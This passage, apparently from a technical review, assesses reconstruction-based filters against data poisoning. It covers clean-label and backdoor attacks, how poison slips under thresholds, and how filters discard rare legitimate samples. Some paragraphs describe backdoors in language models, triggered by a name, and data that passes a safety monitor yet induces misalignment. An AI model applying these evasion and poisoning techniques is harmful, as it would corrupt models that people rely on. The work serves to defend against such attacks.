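Whether review helps depends on the kind of poison. If the attacker changed both images and labels, reviewers as accurate as the annotators that Zeng and colleagues tested would return about 4,500 of the 4,995 flagged clean images to the dataset, along with about 10 of the 95 poisoned ones, which is usually a good trade. But against clean-label poison, which the annotators mostly missed, reviewers would return more than 80 of the 95. Reviewers may also do worse than the annotators did, since fewer than 2% of the images they see would be poisoned, compared with 10% in the test.

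Reviewing flagged images is best when the poison involves visible triggers or wrong labels, or when clean samples are hard to replace. Deleting them is better if the team is worried about clean-label poison and has data to spare. The team can also use two thresholds, deleting images that score above the higher one and reviewing those between the two.

People can also discover things that a distance can't show. Chen and colleagues point out that identifying poisoned samples helps trace who supplied them. If 40 flagged photographs came from one account, the team could remove everything else from that account, including any poison the filter missed. *AutoDetect* aims to flag images without erasing them for a similar reason, because a defender may learn from them what an opponent is attempting.

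Huang and colleagues found a backdoor that no one had planted. The highest-scoring images in their original, unpoisoned dataset included similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the data. The researchers reconstructed a trigger from the cake and added it to other photographs, and their CLIP model matched 92% of these to the cake's caption. A trigger recovered in the same way worked 99% of the time on a public model trained on a larger web collection.

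## Poisoned samples that reconstruct well

A filter misses a poisoned sample when the sample's distance falls below the threshold. This can happen because the attacker's change is small compared with the variation among clean images, because the generative model reproduces the change, or because the attacker changed only the image's label.

### How much each kind of poison adds to the distance

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to a clean image x, and the generative model removes it completely, so that the reconstruction is still R(x). The mean squared error becomes

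**(1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ + δⱼ − R(x)ⱼ)² ≈ L(x) + (1/n) Σⱼ δⱼ²**

where L(x) is the error of the clean image and n is the number of pixel values. The approximation holds if δ is unrelated to the model's own mistakes. The attack then adds the average of δ² to the error, and usually less if the model reproduces part of the change.

Clean-label attacks keep the perturbation δ small. In most of its CIFAR-10 tests, *Witches' Brew* allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if every value changes by the full amount, this adds 0.063² ≈ 0.004 to the reconstruction error. With a limit of 8/255, the change adds at most 0.001. At that limit, with 0.05% of the training images poisoned, the attack worked 80% of the time on ImageNet.

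Whether a filter can detect such an increase depends on how much the reconstruction errors of clean images vary. Suppose these errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the threshold flags 1% of clean images. The table shows how much poison the filter would catch. The increases for the warping, patch and blended pattern are the averages that *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* measured.

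| Attacker's change | Added to the mean squared error | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | 0 | 1% |
| Slight warping | 0.0005 | 1.4% |
| Up to 8/255 per pixel value | at most 0.001 | at most 2% |
| Small patch | 0.0025 | 4% |
| Up to 16/255 per pixel value | at most 0.004 | at most 9% |
| Blended pattern | 0.0100 | 57% |

The results depend on the assumed spread of reconstruction errors on clean images. If the standard deviation were 0.001, the filter would catch up to 95% of images changed by 16/255, but still at most 9% of those changed by 8/255. However, errors this consistent probably require a very accurate model, which is also more likely to reproduce the attacker's change.

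A visible patch is easier to find than the table suggests if the filter scores each image by its worst-reconstructed area, as AutoDetect does. This helps much less against a clean-label change, which adds at most 0.004 to the score of any area. Patches can still get through if they are very small or if the model can reconstruct them, perhaps because some signs in the trusted photographs already have stickers.

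A faint blended pattern should often be detectable too, since it covers the whole image and a model trained on clean photographs hasn't learned to reproduce it. Warping is harder to detect because a slightly warped stop sign looks much like one photographed from another angle, so the model may reproduce it almost exactly. Perceptual distance gives warping more weight, but no more than it gives a small patch.

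None of these estimates is guaranteed for an autoencoder, which can reconstruct some images well even when they lie far from its training data.

### Ordinary images

A filter that examines only images cannot detect flipped labels. Cinà and colleagues describe a real case in which extremists tried to poison Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels under a false, antisemitic label. The pictures needed no alteration. Label-aware filters can catch such samples, and according to *Witches' Brew*, label flipping is easy to detect by comparing each label with those of similar images.

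An attacker can also target one subgroup with ordinary-looking samples, such as genuine photographs of stop signs in heavy rain labelled "speed limit". The classifier could then fail in the rain while its overall accuracy barely changed. The distance does not separate these poisoned photographs from clean ones taken in the rain, because it depends mainly on whether the trusted set includes rain. If so, both reconstruct well, and the filter keeps them. If not, both reconstruct badly, and the filter removes real data along with the poison. This follows from how the filter works, but no one appears to have measured it.

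### Attacks that got past other filters

The outlier detector in *Witches' Brew* caught 248 poisoned images where guessing would have caught 200. It did no better relative to guessing when it removed twice as many images from the same CIFAR-10 class, catching 467 of the 2,000 poisoned images where guessing would have caught 400. In that second test it flagged 23% of the poisoned images and 18% of the clean ones, so it could hardly distinguish them.

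About 1,530 poisoned images would remain. In another test, 500 were enough for the attack to succeed 90% of the time. In the paper, the poisoned images were also spread out like clean ones in the classifier's features, so replacing pixel error with a feature distance might not help. But the detector was not a generative model trained on trusted data, so these figures do not measure how well a reconstruction filter would do.

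Koh and colleagues attacked a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails. Adding 3% poison, about 124 samples, raised its error from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, the same share of poison raised error from 12% to 29%. They tested the five sanitisation methods listed in the first section one at a time, with each removing 5% of the training data. They counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage against all five.

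None of the five methods was a generative model trained on trusted data, though the singular value method came closest. A trusted set would prevent poison from distorting the main directions that method finds. It would also stop poisoned samples from being each other's nearest neighbours, which is how they evaded another of the five methods.

But a trusted set would have made little difference to the two methods based on class centres, because 3% poison hardly moved the centres. Koh and colleagues found that their attack was only slightly weaker when they designed it against a fixed filter fitted to clean data. The poisoned samples could do damage while staying within the range of the clean data. A reconstruction filter would probably define that range more tightly, but an attacker could still look for harmful samples inside it.

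Other defences have failed in similar ways. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) showed on handwritten digits that De-Pois, the GAN-based filter, fails against an attacker who knows it is in use. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested language-model training and found that data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

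### When clean data strengthens poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poison, so the clean data left after filtering may not dilute any poison the filter missed.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on a mix of poisoned and clean images. The 500 poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The clean images were correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7s. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

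This happens because the digits 0 to 4 always appear with the patch in the poisoned data, so either the digit or the patch could account for the label "7". Clean images of the same digits without the patch rule out the digit as the cause. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean data, but the clean data made the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

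The result was more extreme with language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The poisoned lists contained no German words, so a filter looking for unusual content would have had very little to detect.

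They propose a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

**L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))**

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q is 1 if the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. L is 1 when the attack fully succeeds.

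The formula helps show what happens when a filter catches only some of the poison. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants (a = 50 and c = 1,500), q = 1 and 100,000 clean examples, L is 0.76 for 5,000 poisoned examples, 0.62 for 2,500 and 0.25 for 500. Removing poison therefore always weakens the backdoor if the clean data stays the same, but catching half of it reduces L by less than a fifth. In the experiment, the model began to learn the backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples, which is roughly how many would remain if a filter caught 90% of the original 5,000.

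Replacing discarded samples with new clean ones is riskier. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the model answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. If the road-sign team mixed a heavily poisoned batch with its own clean photographs of the same signs, the backdoor could become stronger.

Testing suspect data separately could also mislead the team. If it trains a trial classifier on the flagged photographs alone and finds no backdoor, it might return them to the pool. But the backdoor might appear only after training on the full mixture, so the trial should use that mixture.

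Clean examples that contain the trigger seem to weaken a backdoor instead. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced some of the unwanted responses to a trigger prompt with clean responses to the same prompt, and the backdoor became weaker in every setup. For the road-sign team, the equivalent would be correctly labeled stop signs with harmless yellow stickers. A reconstruction filter would tend to discard these because they reconstruct as badly as the poison, while keeping the plain stop signs that can strengthen a backdoor.

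It isn't clear how often this would matter in practice. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and only in fine-tuning. When poison was so rare that many training batches contained none, adding more clean data weakened the poison again. The effect also depended on the trigger, since removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings. This is some support for repairing images by erasing triggers.

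### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that a filter can be useful without stopping every attack, because it limits what an attacker can do and leaves less for other defences to catch. There is some evidence for this. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the sanitisation methods, so they had to develop new ones. They also gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure. Cinà and colleagues note that such knowledge is not always realistic, though it is useful for worst-case tests of a defence.

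Even with these advantages, the attacks did not always do much damage. With 3% poison, one attack raised error from about 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, but had no appreciable effect on error in distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s. Koh and colleagues considered the limit on distance from the class centre essential, because without it an attacker could change the classifier arbitrarily.

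Adding a second filter, which measures distance along the line between the class centres, reduced the error further. With 1% poison, error on the dogs and fish reached 8% when the attacker didn't have to evade this filter and 5% when they did. The singular value and nearest-neighbour methods added almost nothing, so a second filter is useful only if it removes harmful samples that the first one lets through.

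A filter may also force the attacker to make smaller changes, which tend to work less well. The attack in *Witches' Brew* succeeded 90% of the time on one type of network with changes of up to 16/255. It succeeded 45% to 55% of the time on a separate benchmark with the same type of network and a limit of 8/255. It succeeded in only one of five runs against a Google image-classification service whose model the attacker didn't know, even with changes of up to 32/255. If an attacker changed every pixel value by the full 32/255, the error would rise by about 0.016, and the filter in the table would catch about 95% of the poisoned images.

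Catching half of the poison may not be enough to stop an attack. When the researchers removed a random half of a poisoned ImageNet training set, clean and poisoned images alike, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. After they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five. A filter that removed mainly poison should do better than random removal.

Training methods that limit each example's influence are another possible layer of defence. *Witches' Brew* tested differentially private training, which adds noise to the model's updates, but bringing attack success below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. A label check has much smaller drawbacks and covers the flipped labels that reconstruction misses. Human review can also help. Koh and colleagues point out that their poisoned text samples, which were only lists of word counts, might not correspond to any grammatical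 sentence, so a person could notice problems that automated filters missed.

These results support using several different checks, but none comes from testing a reconstruction filter against an attacker who has adapted to it. Koh and colleagues warn that testing a defence only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security. When the road-sign team plants its own poison to test the filter, it should therefore include both stop signs with yellow squares and samples designed to reconstruct well.

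## The loss of rare legitimate samples

A filter also mistakenly discards some clean samples. These tend to be rare legitimate samples from classes, groups or conditions that the trusted set barely covers.

### Why rare samples reconstruct badly

Training lowers a generative model's average error over the trusted set, so a group that makes up 1% of the set has little effect on what the model learns. The linear filter that reconstructs x as ββᵀx is the easiest case to work out. Suppose a share p of the trusted photographs show snow, and snow shifts a photograph by a vector m that is unrelated to the other ways photographs vary. The variance along m is then

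**p(1 − p)‖m‖²**

Suppose a fraction p of the photographs show snow, and snow adds a vector m to a photograph. The variance due to snow is then p(1 − p)‖m‖², which is 0.25‖m‖² if half the photographs show snow, but only 0.0099‖m‖² if 1% do. The filter keeps the directions with the most variance, so at 1% it will probably drop the direction of m and reconstruct every photograph with the same, average amount of snow. That adds p²‖m‖², or 0.0001‖m‖², to the squared error of a photograph without snow, and (1 − p)²‖m‖², or 0.98‖m‖², to that of a photograph with snow, which is almost 10,000 times as much.

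A small trusted set may also miss the group. If the road-sign team draws 100 photographs at random, the chance that none comes from a group making up 1% of the data is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If there are 20 such groups, about seven will be missing. With 300 photographs, the chance of missing any given group falls to 5%, but the set will contain only about three photographs from each.

A filter can have a low average false positive rate and still discard every legitimate sample of a rare kind. Suppose 200 of 10,000 clean photographs of signs show snow, and the filter has a false positive rate of 5%. It discards 500 clean photographs, which could be all 200 with snow and about 3% of the others. If the classifier's accuracy on snowy signs then drops from 90% to 40%, its overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point. A conformal threshold would allow this because it limits only the average false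 positive rate.

### Minority samples deleted along with poison

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured this problem using EPIc, the defence introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. EPIc repeatedly deletes samples whose gradients (the changes they would make to the model's parameters) are far from those of other samples.

The experiments used two image collections. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. About 1% show water birds on land. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces, which the model has to classify as blond or not blond. About 1% show blond men. The main EPIc test on CelebA used a random tenth of the photographs.

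EPIc eventually deleted almost all the poison. It deleted the smallest group at a similar rate and the large groups much more slowly. It deleted land birds on water, which made up about 4% of Waterbirds, at a rate in between.

To isolate the cost, the researchers also ran a version of EPIc that never deleted samples from under-represented groups. They compared the two versions by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

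| Dataset and attack | Worst group, minority protected | Worst group, standard EPIc | Overall, minority protected | Overall, standard EPIc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, flipped labels | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

On CelebA, the deletions lowered worst-group accuracy by 14 points but barely changed overall accuracy. The Waterbirds differences are less certain because each figure averages only three runs, which varied by several points.

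The gap on CelebA also shrank as the dataset grew, from 14 points with a tenth of the photographs to 9 with a fifth, 4 with half and 2 with all (43.6% against 45.9%). In a separate test with a different attack, training on all of CelebA without a filter gave a worst-group accuracy of 41% to 47%, so EPIc seems to explain little of the poor worst-group accuracy on the full dataset. The harm was greatest when the minority group had only about 150 photographs, which is closer to the road-sign team's situation.

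The pattern also appeared in federated learning, where users train a model on their own data and send in the updates. Taking the median of the updates, which limits the influence of unusual ones, lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points without lowering overall accuracy.

EPIc uses gradients and has no trusted set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues only conjecture that filters based on a clean set would do the same harm, because a set of 10 to 1,000 samples is unlikely to contain enough from each minority group.

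### An impossibility result

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a trial model has a higher loss on poison than on any legitimate minority group. The result applies to data with two classes and one two-valued attribute, such as the background, when the poison is made by flipping labels.

Let q_g be the average probability that the trial model gives the correct label on clean images from group g. If the attacker flips the labels of images from that group, the false label gets 1 − q_g on average. The attacker chooses the easiest group, for which the average is q_max. Since there is little poison, the proof assumes that the model fits this clean group better than it fits flipped images from any group. For every group g, this means that

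**q_max > 1 − q_g, and therefore 1 − q_max < q_g**

So the model gives poisoned labels a lower probability, on average, than the labels of any clean group. If q_max is 0.99 for plain signs and q_g is 0.60 for snowy ones, the labels of flipped plain signs get an average probability of 0.01. A randomly chosen poisoned image will have a higher loss than a randomly chosen snowy one more than 90% of the time if the two probabilities are independent and share a standard deviation of at most 0.07.

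Anyone who looks for minority samples among the highest losses will therefore find poison first. The paper concludes that a loss threshold cannot separate the two. This is a bigger problem for methods that try to help minority groups by giving more weight to high-loss samples than for a filter, which would delete the poison first. The defender would still have to know when to stop deleting to avoid losing the minority samples. The proof does not cover EPIc, reconstruction distances or clean-label poison.

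### Detection in imbalanced data

The conjecture about clean-set filters referred to two defences, ASSET and CT. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) later tested both on versions of CIFAR-10 with fewer images in nine of the ten classes. They also tested their own detector, RPP, which adds random noise to an image and measures how much a classifier's predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so RPP flags the images whose predictions change least. It sets its threshold by applying a conformal rule to 100 clean images.

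These are the averages over their ten backdoor attacks, with the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate:

| Defence | Largest class twice the size of the others | Largest class 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 62%, 26% | 8%, 6% |
| CT | 75%, 13% | 4%, 6% |
| RPP | 91%, 11% | 71%, 13% |

Class imbalance made ASSET and CT miss nearly all the poison, while their false positive rates fell. These results neither confirm nor refute the conjecture, because Lin and colleagues don't report false positives by class. When one class is 100 times as large as each of the other nine, those nine together make up about 8% of the data, so a filter with a 13% false positive rate could discard all of their samples or none. RPP's false positives may even come mostly from the large class, where predictions are likely to be most stable.

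RPP's false positive rate was also more than twice its intended limit of 5%. One possible reason is that the classifier had trained on the pool but not on the calibration images, which would make its predictions steadier on clean images from the pool.

Class imbalance also helps attackers. In a dataset of handwritten digits where one class was far larger than the rest, poisoning 0.3% of the data was enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 95% of the time. The poison consisted of digits from the small classes, relabelled as the large one.

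### Removal rates by group size

The clearest figures on whose data filtering removes come from a privacy study, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, August 2026). Its filter removes outliers that a model might otherwise memorise, to make it harder to tell from the trained model whether a particular sample was in its training data. The filter isn't aimed at poison.

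They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into even and odd. Most even digits were red and most odd digits blue, with a minority of each in the other colour. They varied the size of that minority:

| Minority share of each class | Blue even digits removed | Red odd digits removed | Majority digits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| 5% | 27.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
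| 10% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| 25% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 0.8% to 1.1% |

These rates imply that the filter removed about 1.6% of the whole dataset every time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the filter removed all of both minority groups or 4% of them.

A filter with a trusted set may behave similarly, but the available tests don't show whether it does. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues recorded how each sample's loss changed during training, then discarded the 40% of samples whose loss curves were farthest from those of 250 trusted samples. On German traffic signs, with one attack at a time, the retrained classifier's average accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 97.6% without the defence. The dataset has 43 classes of unequal size, averaging 2.3% of the data each, so a drop of 3 points could hide the loss of an entire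 class. Alex and colleagues warn that their method may flag samples from small classes more often because their loss curves may be unstable, but they did not measure this.

### A filter that kept the poison

A filter fitted to poisoned data can confuse poisoned samples with real ones. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) made an artificial dataset with three groups of 20 points and added 30 poisoned points to one of them. They then applied TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model and keeps the samples with the lowest losses for the next round. Because the poisoned points outnumbered the real ones in their group, the model fitted the poison and TRIM discarded real points, so the attack did more damage with the filter than without it.

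TRIM's results on real data were mixed. In a test on photographs of faces, attacks lowered accuracy by 24 to 48 points in four groups. TRIM eliminated the drop in one group, reduced it to 6 points in the second and 19 in the third, and left it at 26 in the fourth. Another defence, activation clustering, looks for poisoned samples that form a separate cluster in the classifier's internal representations. On the same photographs, it found every poisoned sample but also removed a quarter of the training data, and the targeted group's drop in accuracy shrank only from 22 points to 19.

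A clean trusted set prevents this failure, but a trusted set selected from the training pool might not, because poisoned samples can outnumber the real samples of a rare class. An attacker needs few poisoned samples to target a small group. In one test by Jagielski and colleagues, 29 poisoned photographs raised a classifier's error on one group of faces by 50 percentage points.

### Why rare samples matter for accuracy

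Losing rare samples would matter less if a classifier could do without them. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that it often can't. An algorithm memorises a sample's label if the model gets that sample right after training on it, but probably wouldn't have otherwise. The degree of memorisation is

**P(right when trained with the sample) − P(right when trained without it)**

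Many datasets have a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of road-sign photograph, each making up 0.01% of all photographs, or 10% in total. In a training set of 10,000, each kind appears once on average, so the classifier has to learn many of them from a single photograph. Deleting one of these photographs would lower accuracy by at most about 0.01 percentage points, but deleting all of them could lower it by as much as 10. This is why, in Feldman's theory, an algorithm may need to memorise such examples, including some that turn out to be useless, to get close to the best possible accuracy.

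Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by estimating how much individual training examples affect individual test examples. They found that neural networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. For example, a classifier that had memorised a snow-covered stop sign and a rare warning sign might do better on the warning sign in snow.

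The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

Memorisation also explains why filters confuse rare samples with bad ones. According to *SoK* (2023), a review, useful rare samples and mislabelled ones look the same when measured only by how strongly the model memorises them, but only the useful ones help the model with other samples. A defender could therefore check whether flagged samples improve accuracy on trusted photographs of rare conditions. This check would require enough such photographs, and it might miss backdoor samples with correct labels, which can also improve accuracy on clean images.

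### Trusted sets balanced by group

The most direct remedy is to include enough samples from every group in the trusted set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues proposed this but did not test it, and no one appears to have tested it with a reconstruction filter. The nearest evidence concerns classes. SAGE discarded far fewer clean images when its verified images came equally from every class, and De-Pois performed worse when its trusted set lacked some classes.

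Lin and colleagues changed only the calibration set. When it had the same imbalance as the pool, with one class 100 times as large as the others, RPP caught about 72% of poisoned images and flagged 13% of clean ones, almost the same as in their main test. But the calibration set affects only RPP's threshold. In a reconstruction filter, the trusted set also determines what the model can reproduce, so its balance should matter more.

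Balancing the trusted dataset takes a lot of work. A team sampling at random would need about 3,000 photographs to find 30 from a group that makes up 1% of the data, so it would have to search specifically for rare cases such as stop signs with snow on them. It also has to know which groups exist. If it fills the gaps with photographs from untrusted sources, an attacker can supply poisoned ones. A model that learns to generate patches of snow on a stop sign may also be able to generate a white sticker, so the filter could miss a sticker used as a backdoor trigger.

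### Separate thresholds

If snowy photographs reconstruct worse than others, the team can give them a higher threshold so that the filter discards the same share of clean photographs from each group. Limiting that share to 1% for each of 43 types of sign with conformal thresholds would need 4,257 calibration photographs, while a 5% limit would need 817. Small groups could share a threshold, but then the rarest could again lose most of their photographs.

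None of the studies above tested this remedy with reconstruction distances. Comparing samples within a class is not enough to protect that class, since SCR does this and still lowered accuracy on the attacked class by 2 to 4 points.

The higher threshold also makes poison easier to hide. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 for ordinary photographs and 0.05 for snowy ones. A trigger that adds 0.01 to the distance would push many ordinary photographs over the limit, but a snowy photograph with a distance of 0.03 would rise only to 0.04 and pass. An attacker could exploit this by photographing signs in the snow. If the filter chooses the threshold by the submitted label, the attacker can also pick the label with the highest threshold.

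### Lower weights instead of deletion

The defender could keep suspicious samples but give them less weight in training, say a fifth of the normal weight. Rare legitimate samples would then keep some influence, but so would poisoned samples, and an attacker could make up for the lower weight by submitting more poison. The studies above did not test weights based on reconstruction distance.

Raising the weight of rare samples is riskier. Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the samples it gets wrong, and repeats them many times in a second training run. This is meant to help minority groups, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that it repeated nearly all the poison as well. On CelebA, with 1% poison, a backdoor worked 97.7% of the time after this treatment, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the repeated samples.

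They then tried using EPIc to decide which samples not to repeat. On Waterbirds, getting attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. A perfect detector would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80% at the same attack success, so the problem was EPIc's failure to distinguish poisoned samples from rare legitimate ones.

Purification also avoids deletion, but it can turn a rare sample into a common one by removing the snow from the sign.

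### Human review and reporting by group

A person can see that a snow-covered stop sign is legitimate, so human review of flagged images should rescue many rare samples. The annotators that Zeng and colleagues tested kept about 91% of clean images, though this figure does not show how they did on unusual ones. An attacker can exploit reviewers' leniency by adding clean-label poison to photographs of rare conditions such as snow. The filter would flag these photographs because of the snow, and reviewers would return them to the training set.

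The team can focus its review by recording what share of each group the filter removes, as Modi and colleagues did, and starting with the groups that have the highest rates. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set to spot attacks on particular groups. Such a set only reveals losses in the groups it covers, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If the filter keeps all 20 held-back photographs of snowy signs, its true removal rate for such signs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

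Removal rates from the pool are harder to interpret, because a high rate could mean that the filter is discarding legitimate winter photographs or that someone is poisoning them. An attacker could flood the pool with strange but harmless snowy pictures, hoping that the high removal rate would lead the team to raise the threshold. The team should therefore base any change to the threshold on photographs it took itself.
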